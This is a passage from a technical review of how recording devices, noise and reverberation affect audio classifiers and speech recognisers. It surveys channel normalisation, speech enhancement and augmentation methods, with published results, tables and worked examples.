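Tower recordings helped even though they contain no small drones, perhaps because the model had to learn how aircraft differ from one another and from noise. The model's F1 score still dropped from 91.4% in winter to 49.8% in spring. The ground device recorded all the small drones in both tests, so a change in microphone type can't explain the drop.

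The background is a more likely cause. In the model's internal features, the nearest neighbours of a ground noise clip came from the same season 98.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% for clips of small drones. The noise therefore differed more between seasons than the drones did.

After that, mixing noise from either device into the training clips without changing their labels improved recall the most. The model found many more drones but also raised more false alarms. Because the weak labels have no time stamps, a model can learn to rely on whatever is loudest in a clip, which may not be the drone. Hiding part of the loudest passage is meant to prevent this, but by itself it made little difference to the spring F1 score.

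A larger training set, with more than ten times as many small drones, didn't help this version of the model either. Those recordings also came from field tests, and more examples from the same conditions may do little to help a model work in different ones.

The device could still act as a shortcut, because every small drone was recorded near the ground. The spring test contains 2,545 clips of small drones and 2,549 of noise from the ground device. A model that recognised only the device, and reported a drone in every ground clip, would find all the drones and be right half the time:

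$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 67\%$$

That is more than the first three versions in the table achieved, or the 55.4% of the best publicly available detector in the study. But the version with learned filters can't have relied on the device alone, because its precision of 92.7% means it mistook at most about 5% of the ground noise for drones.

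Vilhurin and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell the two devices apart by their noise. The AUC on the spring recordings was 97% with their basic training set-up and 69% with the improved one. But a measure of how the drone detector's features cluster suggested that the improved versions separated the devices at least as clearly as before. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the improvements made the features less dependent on the device.

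The best single model reached an F1 score of 78.6% in spring, and a combination of two models reached 82.2%. The paper's abstract compares the 78.6% with the 55.4% of the public detector, which was not trained on these recordings. A fairer comparison is with an existing system from Zvook, the company that supplied the data. That system was trained on the same larger set and scored 69.1%.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the recording device, because the two kinds of device also differ in height, surroundings, background noise and the aircraft they record. Isolating it would require putting both devices on the same tower, or both on the ground, and recording the same drone as it flies past.

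## Can the effect of the channel be removed before classification?

If a new recorder makes a classifier less accurate, one option is to correct the recordings rather than change the classifier. A microphone with a fixed response adds a constant to each band of the log-mel spectrogram, so subtracting the right constants would undo its effect. These constants are hard to find because a recording contains only the sum of the microphone's effect and the original sound.

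### Subtracting each band's average

Let $S[b,t]$ be the value that band $b$ would have in frame $t$ without the microphone, and $c[b]$ the constant that the microphone adds. Over a clip of $T$ frames, the average of the recorded values is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(S[b,t] + c[b]\big) = \bar{S}[b] + c[b]$$

Subtracting this average from every frame gives

$$\big(S[b,t] + c[b]\big) - \big(\bar{S}[b] + c[b]\big) = S[b,t] - \bar{S}[b]$$

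Subtracting the average removes the constant without having to measure it. The method is called *cepstral mean subtraction* because speech engineers usually apply it to the cepstrum, a further transform of the log spectrum. That transform is linear, so subtracting the average before or after it has the same effect.

Suppose a good microphone in a metro station records levels of 60, 62 and 58 decibels in one frequency band over three frames. A phone that is 6 decibels weaker in that band records 54, 56 and 52. Subtracting each recording's mean turns both into 0, 2 and −2. But a quiet park recorded at 40, 42 and 38 decibels also becomes 0, 2 and −2, so this band no longer helps to tell the park from the station.

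The subtraction removes everything that stays constant during the clip, including a steady ventilation hum and the room's strengthening or weakening of particular frequencies. This does little harm to a speech recogniser, since these things don't distinguish one word from another, but it removes some of a scene classifier's best evidence. The subtraction doesn't remove the smearing of one sound over the next, which makes reverberant speech hard to recognise.

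Two related methods work continuously instead of once per clip. RASTA (relative spectral processing) filters each band's values over time, and weakens changes that are much slower or faster than those of speech. A constant is the slowest change possible, so it disappears too. *Per-channel energy normalisation* (PCEN) divides the energy $E$ in a band by a running average $M$ of its recent values, then compresses the result:

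$$\text{PCEN}[b,t] = \left(\frac{E[b,t]}{(\epsilon + M[b,t])^{\alpha}} + \delta\right)^{r} - \delta^{r}$$

If a microphone cuts the energy to a quarter, both $E$ and $M$ fall to a quarter. With $\alpha = 1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the ratio doesn't change. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it falls by about 7%. PCEN also suppresses steady noise, which Kośmider considers a drawback for scene classification because the noise may help identify the place.

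### Correcting the device but keeping the room

Kośmider avoids this cost by averaging over many recordings from a device instead of over one clip. To make a recording from phone B resemble one from device A, his *spectrum correction* multiplies each frequency by the ratio of the two devices' responses. He estimates the ratio from the recorded amplitudes $A_A$ and $A_B$:

$$C_{B \to A}(f) = \frac{H_A(f)}{H_B(f)} \approx \frac{\text{geometric mean of } A_A(t,f)}{\text{geometric mean of } A_B(t,f)}$$

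Both means cover all frames of all recordings from that device. The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product, and the geometric mean of several ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. If device A measures 2 and 8 where B measures 1 and 2, the ratios are 2 and 4, and their geometric mean is 2.83. The geometric means for A and B are 4 and 1.41, and their ratio is also 2.83. The two devices therefore don't have to record the same sounds at the same time, as long as they record a similar mixture of sounds.

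The rooms cancel in this ratio because both devices have, on average, recorded the same kinds of place, which leaves only the difference between the devices. In the example, the correction adds 6 decibels to every recording from the phone. The station recordings then measure 60, 62 and 58 again, and the park recordings measure 40, 42 and 38, so the correction preserves the difference between the two places.

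In a log spectrogram, subtracting a separate average for each device and band has the same effect. Subtracting a single average over all devices would not work, because it would shift every recording by the same amount.

Kośmider compared the methods on the city recordings from DCASE 2019. The data comprised 40 hours from the binaural recorder (device A) and three hours from each of two phones (B and C):

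| Treatment | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| RASTA | 60.2% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| PCEN, averaging over 0.01 seconds | 69.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| PCEN, averaging over 0.2 seconds | 64.0% | 58.6% | 64.4% |
| Mean subtraction for each clip | 63.9% | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Spectrum correction, simultaneous recordings | 73.4% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| Spectrum correction, separate recordings | 73.1% | 65.9% | 71.4% |

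Subtracting each clip's mean raised accuracy on the phones but lowered it by almost 8 points on device A. Spectrum correction helped more on both phones. It also raised accuracy on device A, probably because the classifier could learn more from the phone recordings once they resembled the others. A system that used spectrum correction won that year's DCASE task on mismatched devices.

The method needs very little data. With a correction calculated from a single recording, accuracy was 65.6% on phone B and 69.0% on phone C. Using 128 recordings gave 64.6% and 71.1%.

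But the training data included recordings from both phones, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a phone that was new to the classifier. The developer must also know which device made each recording. Spectrum correction, like the fixed correction in the *Mic2Mic* tests, can't undo gain control or noise suppression.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

Mezza, Habets and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Acoustic Scene Classification Using Band-Wise Statistics Matching*, tested a similar correction on classifiers that had learned only from device A. They altered the phone recordings just before classification and did not retrain anything. For each band, they gave the phone recordings the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the training data:

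$$x' = \sigma_{\text{source}}\, \frac{x - \mu_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{target}}} + \mu_{\text{source}}$$

Matching the means cancels a fixed filter. Matching the standard deviations could also help with a phone that compresses the difference between loud and quiet passages. If a band's standard deviation is 5 decibels on the phone and 10 in the training data, the formula doubles every departure from the mean. This scaling can correct the compression only on average.

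Accuracy on the two phones rose from 22% to 53% with one network and from 20% to 51% with another. Accuracy on device A changed by at most 2 percentage points. When the researchers treated both phones as a single device, accuracy on the phones reached only 48% with the first network and 45% with the second, because an average of the two phones' responses matches neither exactly.

With ten clips from a phone, less than two minutes of audio, the correction beat an earlier method that had to train extra networks for each new device. But matching the average spectrum of each clip separately was worse than no correction, because it gives the park and the metro station the same average spectrum, and these classifiers had learned to tell them apart partly by that spectrum.

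Each set of clips in this test was a random mixture of scenes. If someone has used a new phone only in parks, the averages of its recordings reflect both the phone and the parks, and the correction would make every park sound like an average city location. Mezza and colleagues leave the effect of such one-sided samples to later work.

### Where a transformer holds device information

A developer with no recordings from the new device can still normalize each incoming clip using the clip's own average. In *On Frequency-Wise Normalizations for Better Recording Device Generalization in Audio Spectrogram Transformers*, Primus and Widmer (2023) looked for a way to do this without losing too much information about the scene.

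An *audio spectrogram transformer* cuts the spectrogram into square patches and turns each patch into a token, here a list of 768 numbers. The tokens then pass through a series of self-attention blocks, where each token can take in information from all the others. Convolutional networks work more locally, and a device's response remains visible along the frequency axis even in their inner layers, so earlier researchers normalised those layers too.

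To find out whether this would work in a transformer, Primus and Widmer ran city recordings through a pretrained one. After each block, they calculated means and standard deviations along the frequency axis, along the time axis and across the numbers in the tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the recording device from each set of statistics.

At first, the frequency statistics contained a lot of information about the device, with more in the means than in the standard deviations. After the first self-attention block, most of this information had moved into the values within the tokens, where subtracting an average per frequency could no longer remove it. The frequency statistics also helped to predict the scene, so removing them completely was likely to harm scene classification somewhat.

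Primus and Widmer therefore corrected only the input, and only in part:

$$S'[b,t] = S[b,t] - \lambda\, \bar{S}[b]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and $\lambda = 1$ is ordinary mean subtraction for each clip. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a microphone's offset of 6 decibels shrinks to 0.6. They trained the transformer on device A alone and tested it on nine devices (the figures for the simulated devices are averages of the published values):

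| $\lambda$ | Device A | Phone B | Phone C | Six simulated devices | All unseen devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 52.0% | 66.0% | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.0% | 55.3% | 67.8% | 41.1% | 46.2% |
| 0.9 | 73.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 58.6% | 60.7% |

With $\lambda = 0.9$, accuracy on unseen devices rose by 18 points and accuracy on device A fell by 8. Strong centring therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about a third of the recordings come from unseen devices.

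That estimate depends heavily on the simulated devices, where accuracy rose by 21 points. It rose by 13 points on one of the real phones and 5 on the other. DCASE simulated the devices mainly with a fixed impulse response, and subtracting a mean removes that kind of difference best. If the unseen devices were all like the two phones, the gain would outweigh the loss only if nearly half the recordings came from them.

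The researchers chose $\lambda$ by its results on the test recordings, so the best figure is slightly optimistic, but full subtraction did almost as well. Normalising the inner layers as well gave only 52.3% accuracy on unseen devices, as the analysis had suggested. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help. Normalising each band with the mean and standard deviation of the training set lowered accuracy on unseen devices to 37.3%, because those statistics describe only device A.

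Centring the spectrograms during pretraining as well led to a different compromise, with 79.8% on device A and 52.0% on unseen devices. (Freq-MixStyle, a training method, mixes such band statistics between recordings instead of removing them.)

### Separating the speaker from the channel

In speaker verification, a change of phone can make two recordings of the same person look less alike than recordings of two different people. Researchers long dealt with this after a model had already summarised each recording as a list of numbers, $w$. *Joint factor analysis*, and later *probabilistic linear discriminant analysis* (PLDA), split such a summary into parts. *Sub-vector Extraction and Cascade Post-Processing for Speaker Verification Using MLLR Super-vectors* (2016) gives the PLDA model as

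$$w = \mu + \Phi y + \Gamma z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all recordings, $y$ describes the speaker, $z$ describes the channel and $\epsilon$ is the remainder. The matrices $\Phi$ and $\Gamma$ determine how speakers and channels affect the numbers. To learn them, a developer needs several recordings of each person, with labels that identify the speaker. Whatever stays the same across one person's recordings belongs to $y$, and whatever varies belongs to $z$ or the remainder. PLDA then compares two recordings by calculating how much more probable their summaries are if they share a speaker than if they don't.

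Suppose each recording is summarized by two numbers, and when a person changes phones, the first typically changes by 3 and the second by 0.1. Two recordings that differ by 2 in the first number and 0.1 in the second could easily come from one person using two phones. If they instead differ by 0.1 in the first and 2 in the second, they almost certainly come from different people. *Cosine scoring*, a simpler method that measures the angle between the two summaries, doesn't account for which numbers vary with the phone.

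Researchers disagreed about whether cosine scoring or PLDA handles new conditions better. According to *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021), cosine scoring can be very accurate when training and test conditions match, but it is hard to adapt when they don't. PLDA can learn new conditions with less data and far less computation than retraining the network that summarizes each recording.

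*Adversarial Speaker Verification* (2019) argues for cosine scoring because PLDA's parameters come from the training data and may not suit unfamiliar noise. The two positions are compatible, since PLDA is more useful to a bank that has labelled recordings from its new phone line than to one that can't predict how its customers will call.

### Does cleaning the audio help a recogniser?

None of these corrections removes a refrigerator's noise or a kitchen's late reverberation. *Speech enhancement* tries to remove both before recognition.

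A typical denoiser multiplies the recording by a *mask*, an estimated factor for each frequency and frame that is near 1 where speech dominates and near 0 where noise does. *Weighted prediction error* (WPE), a common dereverberation method, predicts the late tail of the reverberation from earlier frames and subtracts the prediction.

The argument for speech enhancement is strongest when the recogniser was trained on clean speech. Enhancement then brings the input closer to the training data without changing the recogniser. However, recent large recognisers were trained on a lot of noisy speech, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that enhancement increased their errors.

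In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added noise to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations and cleaned them with MetricGAN+, a widely used denoiser. They tested Whisper, Parakeet, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Parrotlet-a, a recogniser for Indian healthcare, on the original recordings and under nine noise conditions. Cleaning raised the error rate for all four models in all ten conditions.

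Cleaning the audio raised the error rate by a median of 3.3 percentage points. With hospital noise at an SNR of 10 decibels, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8% after cleaning. With the strongest white noise, Gemini's rose from 11.2% to 57.8%. Even without added noise, cleaning raised each recogniser's error rate by between 1.3 and 3.2 points.

The test used one denoiser, and that choice matters. Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, compared six denoisers on the same noisy sentences, with Whisper large-v3 as the recogniser. All six improved three standard measures of signal quality, but only one lowered the word error rate:

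| Input to Whisper | WER |
|---|---|
| Noisy speech | 6.5% |
| MossFormerGAN-SE | 6.1% |
| FRCRN-SE | 6.8% |
| MeanFlowSE | 8.3% |
| FlowSE | 8.8% |
| MetricGAN+ | 10.6% |
| Simple mask | 12.1% |

MetricGAN+ was the second worst of the six, so the medical results probably exaggerate the harm that a better denoiser would do.

Removing reverberation can also increase errors. Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues (2025), in *LOTUSDIS*, recorded Thai meetings with microphones between 12 centimetres and 10 metres from the speakers, and trained a version of Whisper on recordings from all distances. Removing reverberation with WPE raised the model's error rate from 21.6% to 35.9% on the near microphones and from 49.5% to 56.1% on the distant ones. A traditional noise reduction method also raised it, to 24.9% and 54.6%. The model had probably learned only from unprocessed recordings, so cleaning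 the audio would have introduced another distribution shift.

A fourth result deserves less weight because something was probably wrong with the set-up. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) found more speech recognition errors in both English and Bengali after cleaning the recordings with SAM-Audio, a general tool for separating sounds. But on the unprocessed English recordings, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 119%, while the much smaller Whisper base had 10.5%.

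### Why cleaner speech can be harder to recognise

One explanation is that denoisers replace familiar damage with unfamiliar damage. *How Bad Are Artifacts?* (2022) introduced a way to test this, and Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, extended it to recordings with competing speakers. They split the cleaned signal into four parts:

$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{interference}} + e_{\text{noise}} + e_{\text{artifact}}$$

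The second and third parts are what remains of other speakers and of the noise. The processing creates the artifact, which is the part of the signal that no combination of scaled and slightly delayed copies of the speech, the other speakers and the noise can produce.

The researchers then varied the size of each kind of error and found that artifacts harmed recognition most. Leftover noise resembles the noisy recordings in a recogniser's training data, whereas artifacts differ between denoisers and rarely occur in natural recordings.

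This also explains why adding some of the original recording back can help. Suppose the original contains speech with an amplitude of 1 and noise with an amplitude of 0.5. Denoising leaves the speech at 1 and reduces the noise to 0.1, but adds an artifact of 0.2. Averaging the two signals gives speech of 1, noise of 0.3 and an artifact of 0.1. The total error has risen from about 0.22 to 0.32, so the mixture is worse by the usual measures. But the artifact is half as strong, so a recogniser that is robust to noise may make fewer mistakes on the mixture.

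Denoisers can also remove weak parts of the speech, such as a quiet "f", along with the noise. A recogniser like Whisper already handles moderate noise well, so denoising can improve its accuracy less than that of a less robust recogniser, but can reduce it just as much.

The denoiser is itself a trained model, so it too can fail on unfamiliar recordings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, trained one on a standard collection of artificially noisy speech called VoiceBank-DEMAND. They tested it on new recordings from that collection and on CHiME-4, which contains speech recorded by a tablet in buses, cafes and streets. The last column gives the results of a mixture described below:

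| Recogniser | Test recordings | Noisy | Denoised | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | VoiceBank-DEMAND | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Whisper | CHiME-4, real noise | 6.5% | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| Parakeet | VoiceBank-DEMAND | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Parakeet | CHiME-4, real noise | 6.2% | 14.7% | 5.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | VoiceBank-DEMAND | 11.4% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | CHiME-4, real noise | 42.2% | 30.9% | 24.0% |

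Denoising helped all three recognisers on familiar recordings. On the real recordings, it more than doubled the errors of Whisper and Parakeet but still helped wav2vec 2.0, a weaker recogniser trained on audiobooks. Another denoiser, Demucs, raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate on the real recordings to 59.0%, so weak recognisers don't always benefit.

### When cleaning still helps

The mixture in the last column combines the noisy recording $y$ with the denoised one $\hat{x}$. Li and colleagues set the proportions by the recogniser's confidence in its transcript of each:

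$$\bar{x} = w\,y + (1-w)\,\hat{x}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{conf}(y)}{\text{conf}(y) + \text{conf}(\hat{x})}$$

In every row of the table, the mixture led to fewer errors than either recording alone. Mixing needs no training or correct transcripts, but the recogniser has to process each sentence three times. It also can't make up for a very poor denoiser. With Demucs, the mixture gave Whisper an error rate of 6.6% on the real CHiME-4 recordings, slightly above the 6.5% without denoising.

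Another option is to clean less. If a denoiser's mask multiplies a part of the spectrum by $A$, a developer can use $A^{\alpha}$ instead. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a cut of 20 decibels becomes one of 5. Huo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in steps and kept the phase of the noisy recording, since the denoisers' corrections to the phase brought no consistent benefit. The table shows the results for FRCRN-SE:

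| Recogniser | Test recordings | No cleaning | Best strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Noise | 17.1% | 10.2% ($\alpha = 0.85$) | 10.4% |
| Whisper | Noise | 6.4% | 5.6% ($\alpha = 0.25$) | 6.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Noise and simulated rooms | 56.5% | 51.6% ($\alpha = 0.7$) | 51.7% |
| Whisper | Noise and simulated rooms | 24.0% | 24.0% ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 25.8% |

The weaker recogniser did best with nearly full cleaning, and Whisper did best with much less. In reverberant rooms, no cleaning strength noticeably helped Whisper. The researchers picked the best strengths from the test results, so a developer would have to choose $\alpha$ on separate recordings. They would also have to check it again after replacing the denoiser or the recogniser.

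Choosing the best strength for each sentence would have reduced Whisper's error rate on the noisy recordings from 5.6% to 3.7%. Finding that strength requires the correct transcript, so an automatic choice could at best match the 3.7%.

Ochiai and colleagues note that training the recogniser on cleaned speech, or jointly with the denoiser, also reduces the problem. Neither approach works with a commercial recogniser that a developer can't alter, and both tie the recogniser to one denoiser. Training on the target speech can also make cleaning unnecessary. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), enhancement helped Whisper recognise speech from people with a motor speech disorder, but the advantage disappeared once Whisper was trained on such speech.

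The case for cleaning the audio first is clearest when there are several microphones. All the teams that Cornell and colleagues reviewed from the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 meeting challenges used *guided source separation*, even though they also had large pretrained models. The method starts from an estimate of who speaks when, then uses the differences between the microphones to isolate each voice. It fits its parameters to each utterance instead of learning them from training data, so there is no mismatch between training and use. It also relies on beamforming, which filters the recorded speech and noise and adds few of the artifacts that a single-microphone denoiser creates.

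The recogniser still benefits from training on processed speech. The challenge organisers found it critical to include separated speech in the training data for one of their baseline recognisers. One team added a neural network to refine the separated voices, but this improved recognition only after the team trained the network to reduce the recogniser's errors.

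## Does training on varied recordings make a model robust?

A developer can train the model on so many channels that it also works on new ones, instead of correcting each recording. Researchers call training for domains with no available data *domain generalisation*. Recording with dozens of devices in dozens of rooms is expensive, so developers usually make altered copies of the recordings they have.

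Suppose a classifier has to tell parks from metro stations. Device A always records one frequency band at 40 decibels in parks and 60 in stations, so a threshold of 50 makes no mistakes. A phone that is 12 decibels less sensitive in that band records stations at 48, so the classifier labels every station a park and its accuracy falls to 50%. The amount the band fluctuates during a clip would give the right answer 90% of the time on either device, but training on device A alone doesn't reward a model for using it, because the threshold already makes no mistakes there.

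Suppose the band's level in each training recording is now shifted by a random amount between −15 and +15 decibels. The threshold fails whenever the shift exceeds 10 decibels in the wrong direction, which happens in one recording out of six, or 17%. The fluctuation fails in only 10%, so a model that can use only one clue now learns the fluctuation. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on the phone and falls from 100% to 90% on device A.

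The model would have kept the threshold if the shifts had been at most 5 decibels, because the threshold would never have failed in training.

### Imitating other microphones

Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, produce such shifts with measured microphones:

1. Take a training recording from device A and decide at random whether to alter it, usually with a probability of 60%.
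2. Pick one of 66 microphone impulse responses at random.
3. Convolve the recording with it, and cut off the extra samples at the end so that the length stays the same.
4. Calculate the log-mel spectrogram and train on it with the original label.

The 66 responses come from MicIRP, a free collection of measurements of vintage microphones. These microphones have a distinctive sound, which makes the altered recordings more varied.

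An altered recording contains the responses of both device A and the vintage microphone. In the log-mel spectrogram, the vintage microphone's response adds a roughly constant offset to each band, as in the example. The method doesn't imitate gain control, noise suppression or a microphone's own hiss.

### Mixing the band statistics of two clips

*Freq-MixStyle* needs no measured responses, because it borrows the character of one training clip for another. It is a version of MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, developed mainly for images. Let $x$ and $y$ be the log-mel spectrograms of two clips. For each band $b$, the method calculates each clip's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over time, and mixes them:

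$$\mu_{\text{mix}}[b] = \lambda\,\mu_x[b] + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_y[b]$$

$$\sigma_{\text{mix}}[b] = \lambda\,\sigma_x[b] + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_y[b]$$

It then gives clip $x$ the mixed statistics:

$$x'[b,t] = \sigma_{\text{mix}}[b]\,\frac{x[b,t] - \mu_x[b]}{\sigma_x[b]} + \mu_{\text{mix}}[b]$$

The label of $x$ stays the same. Suppose a band has a mean of 60 decibels and a standard deviation of 4 in clip $x$, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 in clip $y$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the mixed mean is 57 and the mixed standard deviation is 3.4, so a frame at 64 decibels moves to 60.4. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the formula Mezza and colleagues used to correct phone recordings, except that the statistics come from a single clip.

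The developer chooses a parameter $\alpha$ and how often to apply the method. The program draws $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, most values of $\lambda$ are close to 0 or 1, so an altered clip usually keeps nearly all of its own statistics or takes nearly all of the other clip's.

The original MixStyle calculates one mean for each feature map, the grid of values that one learned filter produces. This works for images but not for differences between microphones. *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with Freq-MixStyle on the DCASE city recordings. Accuracy on unseen devices was 62.0% with neither method, 57.6% with the original MixStyle and 67.7% with Freq-MixStyle.

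They also found that the band statistics help to identify the scene as well as the device. Mixing the statistics of a park recording with those of a metro station recording therefore removes some evidence about the place, which sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Knowledge Distillation from Transformers for Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification*, Schmid, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with and without Freq-MixStyle. Freq-MixStyle raised accuracy from 40.7% to 50.0% on unseen devices and from 62.0% to 63.9% on the real devices. But when the small network also learned from the predictions of a larger one, Freq-MixStyle lowered accuracy on the real devices from 66.2% to 64.4%.

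Freq-MixStyle helps less when the recordings differ in more than their devices. Xiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Mixstyle based Domain Generalization for Sound Event Detection with Heterogeneous Training Data*, combined online clips with street and indoor recordings that had different kinds of label. The method raised a detection score from 0.549 to 0.573 on one collection and from 0.721 to 0.724 on the other.

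### Rooms and codecs

*Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset* (Szőke, Skácel and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can collect transcribed speech for every combination of room, microphone and noise. To cover more rooms, developers instead convolve close-up speech with a room's impulse response, add noise at a random signal-to-noise ratio, and keep the original transcript. Measuring real impulse responses is also slow, so most developers simulate them. The simulator described in *Generation of Large-Scale Simulated Utterances in Virtual Rooms to Train Deep-Neural Networks* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) used millions of different room dimensions to produce training data for Google Home.

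In *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* (2017), Ko, Peddinti and colleagues found that simulated room responses were less effective than measured ones. The difference disappeared when they also added *point-source noises*, which come from one place in the room, such as the sound of a radio. They also cite an earlier far-field system in which augmentation reduced errors by a third.

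Later results suggest that training on many simulated rooms helps, but that the accuracy of the simulation still matters. In *SoundSpaces 2.0* (2022), which presents a room simulator, a recogniser trained on clean speech had a word error rate of 2.4% on clean speech and 29.1% on speech convolved with real room responses. Further training with measured responses reduced the error substantially, and training with the simulator's responses reduced it more, perhaps because they covered more rooms. In *Low-frequency Compensated Synthetic Impulse Responses for Improved Far-field Speech Recognition* (2019), Tang, Meng and Manocha cut far-field errors by up to 8.8% by correcting the low frequencies of simulated responses.

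A varied training set should still include clean recordings. Karafiát, Veselý and colleagues (2017) note that a recogniser trained on noisy speech does poorly on clean speech, just as one trained on clean speech does poorly on noisy speech.

Developers apply codec augmentation last, because a codec compresses sound that the room and microphone have already altered. The developer picks a codec and bitrate at random, converts the recording to the codec's sampling rate, compresses and decompresses it, and converts it back to the original rate. This teaches a model to rely on the parts of the sound that survive compression, but it can't restore the parts that are lost. In fake-speech detection, codec augmentation made error rates more even across phone conditions in tests by Sukhdeve and colleagues, while Abdullah and colleagues got mixed results with paired training.

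### How much do the microphone methods help?

Morocutti and colleagues tested both microphone methods on the DCASE city recordings, in the original ten-second clips and in one-second pieces of them. They used three networks:

- CP-ResNet is a convolutional network with about 4 million parameters.
- A reduced version has fewer than 128,000.
- PaSST is an audio spectrogram transformer with 85 million. Its developers had pre-trained it on AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second clips from YouTube.

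All three then learned from device A, two other real devices and three simulated ones. The unseen devices were the simulated S4 to S6. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs:

| Network | Clip | Device A, neither | Device A, both | Unseen, neither | Unseen, responses only | Unseen, Freq-MixStyle only | Unseen, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-ResNet | 1 s | 70.8% | 69.2% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
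| Reduced CP-ResNet | 1 s | 67.5% | 65.0% | 43.1% | 47.2% | 45.9% | 49.3% |
| PaSST | 1 s | 71.8% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| CP-ResNet | 10 s | 81.9% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 68.7% |
| Reduced CP-ResNet | 10 s | 72.3% | 67.1% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| PaSST | 10 s | 80.1% | 78.5% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |

For CP-ResNet on one-second clips, the two methods together add 11 points on unseen devices and subtract 1.5 points on device A. If all other recordings come from device A, the gain outweighs the loss once about 12% of the recordings come from unseen devices. On ten-second clips, that share rises to a third for CP-ResNet and 62% for the reduced network, so a developer who expects mostly familiar devices is better off training the reduced network without these methods. A small network may not have room to learn both the clues that work on every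 microphone and those that work best on one.

Morocutti and colleagues conclude that neither method helps PaSST on ten-second clips. The impulse responses alone did produce a gain of 0.7 points, but *Mixup*, which blends two clips and their labels and has nothing to do with microphones, produced a slightly larger one. They attribute the result to PaSST's earlier training on AudioSet, whose clips are also ten seconds long and come from a great variety of devices.

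The augmentation alters a recording in nearly the same way as DCASE's simulation of the unseen devices. Across the three real devices, the two methods lowered CP-ResNet's accuracy on one-second clips from 65.7% to 64.9%, even though these devices also supplied training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a new physical phone.

Kim, Yang and colleagues developed a related remedy, partial normalisation of each frequency band, and tested it on two real phones, B and C, whose recordings were not used in training. It raised accuracy from 41.4% to 49.2% on one phone and from 54.2% to 62.0% on the other. This makes it plausible that augmentation against fixed frequency responses would also help on real phones.

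### A score for evenness

To compare methods with one number, Morocutti and colleagues introduced the *device generalisation score*, the standard deviation of the accuracies on the individual devices:

$$\text{DG} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}(a_d - \bar{a})^2}$$

Here $a_d$ is the accuracy on device $d$, $\bar{a}$ is the mean accuracy over all devices, and $D$ is the number of devices, nine in this test. A lower score means that accuracy varies less between devices. For CP-ResNet on one-second clips, the two methods reduced the score from 7.7 to 3.3.

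The score is useful only alongside the accuracies, because it can also improve when the best device gets worse. If CP-ResNet's accuracy on device A had dropped from 70.8% to 60% and nothing else had changed, the score would have improved from 7.7 to 6.1. In a mild case from the results, PaSST's score on ten-second clips improved from 2.8 to 2.4 with both methods, while its overall accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.3%.

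### Do the methods still help in 2025?

Both are still in use. In *Joint Feature and Output Distillation for Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification* (2025), all the large networks train with Freq-MixStyle, and some also with microphone responses. Karasin, Olariu and colleagues (2025), in *CochlScene Pre-Training and Device-Aware Distillation for Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification*, describe the system that won that year's DCASE task, and measured what the 66 responses contributed. They compared them with pre-training on CochlScene, a collection of scenes that volunteers in South Korea recorded on many different devices. The figures are accuracies over all devices, after training on a quarter of the usual labelled data:

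| Network | Neither | Microphone responses | CochlScene | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Mobile, very small | 51.3% | 54.7% | 55.0% | 57.2% |
| CP-ResNet | 55.2% | 54.2% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| BEATs, already pre-trained on AudioSet | 58.2% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 57.0% |

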